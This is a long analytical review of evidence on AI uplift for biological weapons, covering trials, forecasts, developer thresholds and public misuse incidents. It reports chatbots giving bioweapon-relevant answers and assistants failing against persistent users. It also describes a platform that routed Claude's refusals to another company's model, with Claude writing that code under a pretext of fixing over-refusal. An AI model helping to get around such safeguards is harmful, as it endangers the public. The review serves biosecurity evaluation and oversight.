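On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

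These are striking scores for people who had studied philosophy or English, but the results on written questions come from only ten people. Each person worked both with and without a model, which cancels out differences in ability. However, someone could learn from a model and later use that knowledge without it, which would make the measured gain too small. Participants were also badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% of the time without them.

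The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score with models. Someone who copied that model's answers would have outscored most of the participants and the experts' average. Written trials like these therefore largely measure how well the model itself does the task.

On one long virology exercise, people with models did no better than people without them, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2%. Both groups had received the main scientific paper the exercise depended on, and the researchers suspect that this made it a test of reading the right literature rather than finding it. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from leading people to the right source, which is close to supplying a missing fact. This was only one exercise, however, and it was flawed because the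 researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

### Harmless work in real laboratories

The first laboratory trials were too small to be conclusive. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so there was little room for the model to improve their results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people had suggested.

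*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a routine three-day task to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A final chemical check found the intended protein in samples from three people with the model and two without. Even if the model made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in its group by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so nobody in either group relied entirely on their assigned tools.

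Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

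The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five harmless stand-in tasks, three of which the team treated as the core of the sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to choose their own supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before the assessors saw them.

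The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Core: growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
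| Extension: measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The last row shows the main measure, and its figures correspond to five people without models and four with them. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the team counted every participant.

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. However, the team compared several tasks in two overlapping sets of participants, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only comparison.

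Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task like these about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet, perhaps 28% would succeed with models, but the true figure could be as low as 15% or as high as 52%. They estimated that completing all three core tasks was 1.32 times as likely with models. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

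When the tasks were split into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead carries over into later steps. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access helped people get further.

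### Why the gains shrank at the bench

The written and laboratory results differ partly because a correct answer is enough to succeed on a written question, but participants in a laboratory still have to carry it out.

Hong and colleagues suspect that many novices also failed to use the models as effectively as they could have. Participants with models sent about 23 prompts a day on average, yet 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from video than from text. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

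In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The later o1 model mostly avoided making up details like this, but participants complained that its long replies slowed them down.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis from November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the participants' notebooks and conversations to identify a cause of the gap besides tacit knowledge. The DNA task began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials asked for the right ones, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones and then used those. By their last attempt, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

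The manual work looks easier when only the people who started correctly are counted. Of those 29 people, 12 succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models, as well as lack of skill, may explain part of the disappointing result.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the lab. The counts cover only the group with models, which did slightly worse on this task overall than the group without them.

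Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. The Active Site trial gives this argument some support. Using only the internet, more than half of the novices learned to grow cells, a task that calls for skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. But fewer than one in five completed each of the two core tasks that followed, even in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. Inexperience was clearly still an obstacle, but these results cannot show how much of it was a lack of manual skill.

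### How much a null result can hide

So few people completed the core tasks that chance could have changed the main result. If two more people with models had finished, the completion rate would have been 7.8% with models and 6.6% without.

The power of a trial is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that gap, but the tasks proved much harder than the team expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

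Active Site is right to claim only that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that researchers should aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that a trial should instead describe in detail what goes wrong and where. Later developments in the Active Site trial partly support this view, because the notebooks and conversations revealed a problem that was not visible in the success rates. But it took a control group to show that so many people manage some of these tasks without a model.

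### Why results from 2025 may not last

The participants in the Active Site trial mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, all of which are now well behind the leading systems. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and they handle badly written questions much better. Current models might therefore give considerably better help with the early choice in the DNA task. This prediction is based on tests of the models' advice, and the bench work would be no easier than before.

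People also get better at using models, and other companies build tools around them. In a personal account published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, an organiser of the trial suggests that trials may underestimate how much models help in real use for these reasons. But the trial also gave participants advantages that an ordinary user would not have, which could lead it to overestimate that help. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, the tasks were separate and somewhat simplified, and the companies' automatic safety filters were switched off.

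It is difficult to run controlled trials fast enough to keep up with new models. According to the METR account, the trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology test, but took four people more than a year to set up. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The account suggests running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. That schedule is much more useful for hosted models, whose safeguards a company can tighten after a worrying result, than for open-weight models.

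No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, and none appears to have tested how much any model helps trained biologists. The second gap may matter more because trained people are much better able to use a model's advice.

### What a trial of one answer would need

In the Active Site trial, each person with a model sent 23 prompts a day over an average of 37 sessions, or about 850 prompts in total. The whole group sent roughly 65,000, but the share who completed the core tasks did not measurably rise. A typical reply must therefore have contributed very little to finishing the work, at least for these novices and these models.

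A few replies might still have mattered a great deal. In the DNA task, one bad choice near the start could make weeks of careful work useless, so good advice at that point would have helped far more than most of the other 849 replies. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. That could mean only a few replies were useful, or that people who were struggling asked more questions.

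The Scale AI and SecureBio trial separates early help from later help slightly better, because its participants recorded their best guess at regular intervals. On the tests that asked for several correct statements, people with models were ahead at every checkpoint. On most of the task sets, their scores then kept rising, while the scores of people without models hardly changed. Some of the benefit evidently came early and some came later, but participants might have exchanged many messages with the models before even the first checkpoint.

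To isolate the effect of one reply, researchers would have to control who receives it. They could give everyone the same harmless task and access to the internet, and randomly assign people to three equal groups. One group would get a single reply from the model, to one question at a chosen point, another would have the model throughout, and the third would never have it. Researchers could then compare the single-reply group with the group that had no model to measure what one answer adds, and with the group that kept the model to measure how much more people gain from sustained help.

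The researchers would also have to decide whether to give everyone in the first group the same correct reply or let each person ask their own question. Giving everyone the same reply would test the value of the information. Letting people ask their own questions would also test whether novices know what to ask, and some of them would get bad advice. This second design is closer to real life, and its result would depend much more on the model.

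Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a laboratory task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This would suit a trial of one answer very well, because the effect of a reply is easiest to see on the very next step. They also want tasks that few people can complete without a model, since a task that nearly everybody completes leaves no room for improvement. How much the choice of outcome matters is clear from the number of people such a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

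| Effect of the answer | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Success on the next step rises from 50% to 80% | about 40 |
| Success on the next step rises from 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| Completion of the whole project rises from 6.6% to 7.9% | about 6,000 |

A trial half the size of Active Site's could detect the effect of a decisive answer if the researchers already knew which step to watch. Detecting a modest effect on the whole project would take thousands of people, and nobody is likely to fund a trial that large.

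Rare effects are harder to detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a group of at least 100 people for studying determined individuals, who have only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the study might detect help that works about one time in 100. But there is a 37% chance that such an event would not occur at all among 100 people. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people, and the researchers would still need a control group to show that the answer caused the event.

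According to the METR account, most of a trial's cost is fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward once the team has recruited them. Adding a group that receives a single reply would require extra participants and bench space, but the group could share a larger trial's laboratory, tasks and assessors.

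## What has been observed in models in public use

A trial cannot recruit people who mean harm and watch what they do with a chatbot. The nearest substitute is a record of real conversations, and three collections of these became public in 2026. The New York Times published the experiences of scientists who had tested chatbots, the Wall Street Journal reported on ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons, and Anthropic described five research projects that had used Claude.

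### Scientists who tested the chatbots

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on more than a dozen conversations that biosecurity experts shared with the Times. AI companies had enlisted these experts to look for catastrophic risks in their products.

The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the Times that a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Such unrequested information can make a single answer more useful to a beginner by supplying some of what they wouldn't know to ask for. But Relman asked an expert's questions, and a beginner's vaguer ones might have drawn out much less. He was also testing the product before its release, and the company later added some safeguards, though he thought them insufficient.

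Another scientist, who asked the Times not to name him, made a single request to a Google research tool and received a reply of about 8,000 words. He found mistakes in it but thought it could still have helped a malicious person significantly. If a single unsafe answer can matter, it would look roughly like this one. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the request.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that amateurs could succeed, comparing a virus to a Swiss watch that a hobbyist could not take apart and put back together. He did worry about experienced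 people using AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had reviewed some of the Gemini conversations, which came from an earlier model, and found the information publicly available and harmless. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from what a person would need to act.

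The specialists and the companies may both be right, because a plan can be realistic and still leave out most of the work. Outsiders can't tell, because the Times withheld the dangerous parts of the transcripts and The Star mentions no comparison with what the same people could have found using a search engine. No one involved is entirely neutral. The companies are defending their products, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who supplied many of the conversations, has warned about synthetic biology for years and wants companies to restrict much more of it, though he has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI.

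In 2023, Esvelt used ChatGPT's advice to put together a box of unassembled biological components, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. The demonstration got officials' attention, but it stopped before the laboratory work that most novices in the Active Site trial failed to complete, and Esvelt is a genetic engineer rather than a novice.

Outside testing in 2026 found that no major assistant fully resisted persistent users. The companies' case for safety therefore depends mainly on how little unsafe answers help, rather than how rarely they appear.

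### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have been arriving since that summer.

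OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Poisons don't spread from person to person, so the total is a poor measure of how many people asked about anything that could start an epidemic.

Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the replies "deadly accurate", a phrase Pearl quotes from the Journal. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* says the reviewers also found some replies simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow, whereas The Decoder attributes that judgement to OpenAI's employees. The difference matters a little, because employees see how the system behaves across many conversations, while outside reviewers are better placed to judge the biology.

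The published summaries of the review don't give the reviewers' names, the number of exchanges they read or the share that alarmed them, so "some" could mean three replies or a hundred. It is also unclear whether the accurate replies came at the first request or late in a long conversation. Pearl quotes the Journal's description of ChatGPT giving the instructions "patiently", which weakly suggests that they took several messages.

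Nor does ease of reading establish ease of doing, as the Active Site trial showed.

OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers requests to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger, and no US federal law requires it to do more. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company's safeguards had become "significantly stronger". According to The Decoder, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling replies after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn.

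The largest gap is that we don't know who the users were. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT знає, як створити біологічну зброю* reports OpenAI's position that the requests were real attempts to get harmful information, not its own internal tests. The users could still have been students, novelists or people who wanted to see what the chatbot would do. Mediafax's *WSJ* reports that Claude, Gemini and Grok received similar requests, and that people who knew of those exchanges could not tell real attempts from tests.

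Mediafax reports a less ambiguous case, in which a ChatGPT user asked about a poison and mentioned killing their parents, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. The company may have had reason to think the remark was not serious, but the public accounts don't give one. Without such a reason, the decision is hard to reconcile with a policy of reporting credible dangers.

### Five research projects that used Claude

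Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report, which is 154 pages long according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, concerns hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The five biology cases take up a short section near the end. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of this kind from its own platform.

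The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and most of the projects had links to a state. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject | How the scientists used Claude | What Anthropic's biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | A grant application, then editing of later research documents | Blocked the application; the editing went through |
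| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Kept the work off stronger models |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | One grant application, written in about an hour | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom components and software to design new ones | Allowed most of it |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins, plus quarterly progress reports | Allowed most of it |

None of these projects depended on a single answer. The bird flu researcher used Claude to plan studies, analyse data, interpret results and edit the write-up. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mostly "clerical". This is plausible, since the researcher could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weaker models. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the help it describes includes study design, which few scientists would call clerical.

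The smallpox-related grant application comes closest to a short exchange that made a decisive difference. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole document in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus. The laboratory would still have had to win the money and do the experiments, but a trained person can now get this much skilled writing and planning in a single sitting.

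Anthropic's filter blocked a request about gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, but the project continued. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and this work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. Claude's refusals had been frustrating the platform's customers, so its developer built a system to send refused requests to another company's model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude's most consequential help in this case may therefore have been with software, which a biology filter would not catch.

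Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the platform case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and it shared its findings with governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days. Anthropic later found that Claude was being used to help edit the virus project's research documents, and infers from this that the scientists had moved beyond a funding proposal.

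### Why nobody could settle what the users intended

Anthropic does not allege that any of the scientists meant harm, though many headlines about these cases mentioned weapons. The bird flu work could help public health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, and the explicit aim of the venom project was to find painkillers and antidepressants. The same results could also help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

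In dual-use biology, a conversation with a model is weak evidence of the user's motive. Anthropic thinks that people who state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, because capable people with harmful aims know that companies are watching and describe their work as innocent. If so, an innocent description does little to show good intent, which is uncomfortable for the great majority of biologists, whose descriptions are true.

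Scientists may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its deputy director before he defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real aim only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

Anthropic relies partly on circumstantial evidence instead, such as military links and efforts to hide. Hiding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cancer researcher in a country without access to Claude would also have to conceal their location to use it. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports is more suspicious, although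 scientists can also keep such details from rivals.

Anthropic banned at least two of the accounts, the venom and toxin ones, for breaking its rules on supported regions. It could establish that without deciding what the research was for.

Among members of the public, dangerous users are hard to identify mainly because they are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a service's 100 million users intend biological harm. A filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would then be dangerous. Reporting every flagged user would overwhelm the police with false alarms, but a company that waited until it was certain would report almost nobody. Reading the surrounding conversation helps, but it takes trained staff, who would have to read many innocent people's messages.

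### What a company can see

A company can monitor only its own service, not private copies of open-weight models. When the platform sent a refused request to a competitor's model, Anthropic could learn that it had done so, but not what the model replied unless the competitor shared it. Some Anthropic customers also use Claude under arrangements in which Anthropic keeps no record of the content, and part of the platform's traffic passed through these arrangements.

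Anthropic concludes that filters alone are not enough. It wants to verify who its users are and which institutions they work for, keep enough data to notice misuse, and offer its strongest biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. These measures would probably have caught some of the five projects sooner. They would also reduce users' privacy, and would not affect models from companies that didn't adopt them.

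Anthropic built its biology filter to keep novices from recreating known weapons with catastrophic potential. The venom and toxin projects involved trained people and new compounds, so they passed largely unimpeded, as the company had intended, and a count of blocked requests would have missed them.

None of the published numbers is a rate of misuse. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel. The Journal's "hundreds" includes only people who were noticed, so a rise could mean more misuse or better detection. Companies also decide what to disclose, and they withhold names and details for good reasons, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

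The toxin researcher did, however, tell Claude details that the official progress reports were meant to obscure. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see parts of dual-use research that even governments do not, which could give early warning of a dangerous programme. This is possible only while the people involved keep using a monitored service.

### Whether any answer has led to a weapon

No public case links a chatbot's answer to a completed biological weapon. The closest is a terrorism prosecution in India. Police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor in November 2025 (the Times gave the month as August) and accused him of preparing the toxin ricin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search.

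It is uncertain whether the doctor made any ricin. Shortly after his arrest, The Federal's *Ricin terror plot* reported that he had begun preliminary processing and police were examining whether he had got any further. Prosecutors charged him and two others in May 2026, alleging that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. Forensic work on the seized materials was still under way then, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case*. In August, Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*, reported that a court had refused him bail. The headline described him as caught with the toxin.

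Even if a court finds that he produced some, it will be hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. He had a medical degree, and the prosecution says he also had handlers abroad and accomplices who moved money and weapons. Neither Hindustan Times report on the charges mentions AI. OpenAI told the Times that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The case does show that a person accused of planning mass murder thought a chatbot was worth consulting.

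In a California lawsuit, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. The lawsuit does not involve a biological weapon, but it raises the same problem of proof. The complaint says that she used ChatGPT regularly, and that over time her use turned to the marriage and then to poison. Even if every allegation is true, this is an example of sustained influence more than of one answer. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

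Someone who carried out an attack after using a chatbot might have managed it without one. Pearl gives the example of Boko Haram fighters in Nigeria, who reportedly took a chatbot's advice on modifying motorcycles, practised a lot and then used them in an attack. He suspects that a good book on the subject would have helped them just as much. An investigator can recover a conversation from a phone but cannot test what would have happened without it, so a court case will rarely measure how much a chatbot helped the way a controlled trial can.

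The absence of a completed weapon is somewhat reassuring about novices, given how many people have had these models and for how long. It is less reassuring about trained scientists, who are better placed to act on a model's advice. A secret programme might also benefit from a model without leaving any public trace for years.

Anthropic similarly distinguishes between its older and newer models. It says tests of its 2025 models placed them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance. Its most recent models therefore restrict a wide range of dual-use questions, which somewhat hinders legitimate users. The low estimate of uplift in the bird flu case applies only to two of its weakest models, and Anthropic published no comparable estimate for the hour another scientist spent with Opus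 5.

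## How forecasters, developers and governments judge the risk

No chatbot is known to have caused an epidemic, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Forecasters offer probabilities instead, and developers choose levels of ability at which they will add safeguards. Both rely on conflicting evidence from trials and question-based tests, and mostly assess how a model could help someone over a whole project.

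### What forecasters expect

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years at a steady rate.

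The panel then considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained some new ability. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year, or one epidemic every 67 years, if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, so even a small probability can justify expensive precautions. Righetti estimated a similar proportional increase.

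The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live flu virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (ways of wording requests that get past the safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The lower estimate assumes both measures, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot's refusals reduce the risk on their own.

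Most of the panel expected no model to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A literal reading of the forecasts implies that the median expert should then have raised the risk estimate to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates after the o3 result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after that result. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, on a slightly broader question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is only rough because this was a different panel. But perhaps the first panel had assumed that a high test score would come with much more advanced AI in general, so the score meant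 less when it came early and without those other advances.

The second survey was mainly a check on the forecasters. They had to predict how many novices in the Active Site laboratory trial would complete all three core tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

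The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were small and chance could explain the differences between them. Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test, then overestimated how much models would help a beginner with lab work.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

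Parry and colleagues also asked about a more alarming result, in which a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices finished with models and 5% without, a fivefold gain. The median outbreak estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. One possible explanation is that about a third of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays constant, since 0.2 + (5 × 0.1) = 0.7. The constant part would include laboratory accidents, which the question also covered, and attacks by people who were already skilled.

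The panel didn't expect such a result soon. Its median forecast for novices with models was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. None of these forecasts concerns a single answer. Most readings of the claim also require a much smaller effect than a fivefold gain from eight weeks of access.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures. Company policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that Opus 4 could give such help, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

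People who pick wild mushrooms use the same standard of proof. They leave behind any mushroom they can't confirm is safe, which doesn't mean they think every one of those is poisonous.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, illustrates the standard with results from the company's trial of written weapons plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold at a 2.8-fold improvement, or 70%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11 points, well below the threshold even at the top of the range. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13 points, a range that includes 70%. Anthropic could therefore clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, even though Opus 4's average was below the threshold and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Reports from expert testers supported the same conclusion.

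The choice of a standard of proof can matter more than the data. In the Active Site trial, the estimated effect of models on a typical task ranged from a 26% reduction in success to more than a doubling. That range neither establishes nor rules out that models double novices' success, so a company that required proof of a doubling before acting would do nothing, while one that required proof against it would add safeguards.

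Anthropic also had a practical motive. In its shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company says it wanted to develop and refine the measures before it needed them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

Clearing a model has become harder since then. All the models in the February report beat the human baseline on the virology test, so Anthropic now reports that score only to show the trend. It did not repeat the written-plan trial for Opus 4.6. Its newest models get the stricter safeguards by default, so it saves such expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter ones. The policy is consistent, but it leaves Anthropic without its best measure of how much its most capable models help. Anthropic admits to significant uncertainty about the real risk from Opus 4 and later models, partly because experts disagree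 about tacit knowledge and partly because it can test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

OpenAI's counterpart is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

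### Known weapons and novel ones

By February 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons addresses the concern that a model might raise individuals or small groups from novices to something like experts. The other covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The concern there is that a model might do the work of several world-class specialists for a team with moderate resources and expert support.

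The company had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from this analysis because it considered access to materials a greater obstacle than knowledge. It described its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, with substantial uncertainty, because Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team.

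Whether a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons now matters much less in practice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic training. The company's newer tests therefore measure whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also records a change to the threshold for novel weapons.

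The most recent decision concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The company again decided that its new model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety documentation by the blogger Zvi, quotes from the exercise behind the decision, in which teams used the model on research projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

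However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. It apparently saved specialists a great deal of time on reading and computing but added much less to their judgement. The time saved is an estimate, and because the exercise covered many hours of collaboration, the effect of any one reply cannot be isolated.

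### One answer, one conversation or months of help

According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, biosecurity experts told the company that models could add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated exchanges. Anthropic therefore designed the safeguards to prevent that kind of sustained help, not to stop people extracting "commonly available single pieces of information", such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent.

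This passage sets aside single facts that are already common, but it doesn't estimate how much a single rare fact matters, so it doesn't show that isolated disclosures hardly matter. It also describes weapons projects as often having one or more bottleneck steps, and the earlier five-stage example showed that one answer can matter most at such a step.

In the shorter announcement, Anthropic draws the boundary more widely. It says the ASL-3 measures are meant to prevent help with "extended, end-to-end" work, and don't aim to defend against jailbreaks unless they are universal, meaning that they work reliably across many harmful requests. ASL-3 was not built to stop someone from getting one uncommon fact with a jailbreak that works for only one question, although its filters might happen to.

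By February 2026 Anthropic was explicitly assuming that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. It acknowledged that someone could conceivably get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. The company said it couldn't take a confident view, but thought that people with months to spend were far more likely to benefit from continuing assistance. If short exchanges did help a lot, the filters would still block many of them, but Anthropic would have less confidence in the protection.

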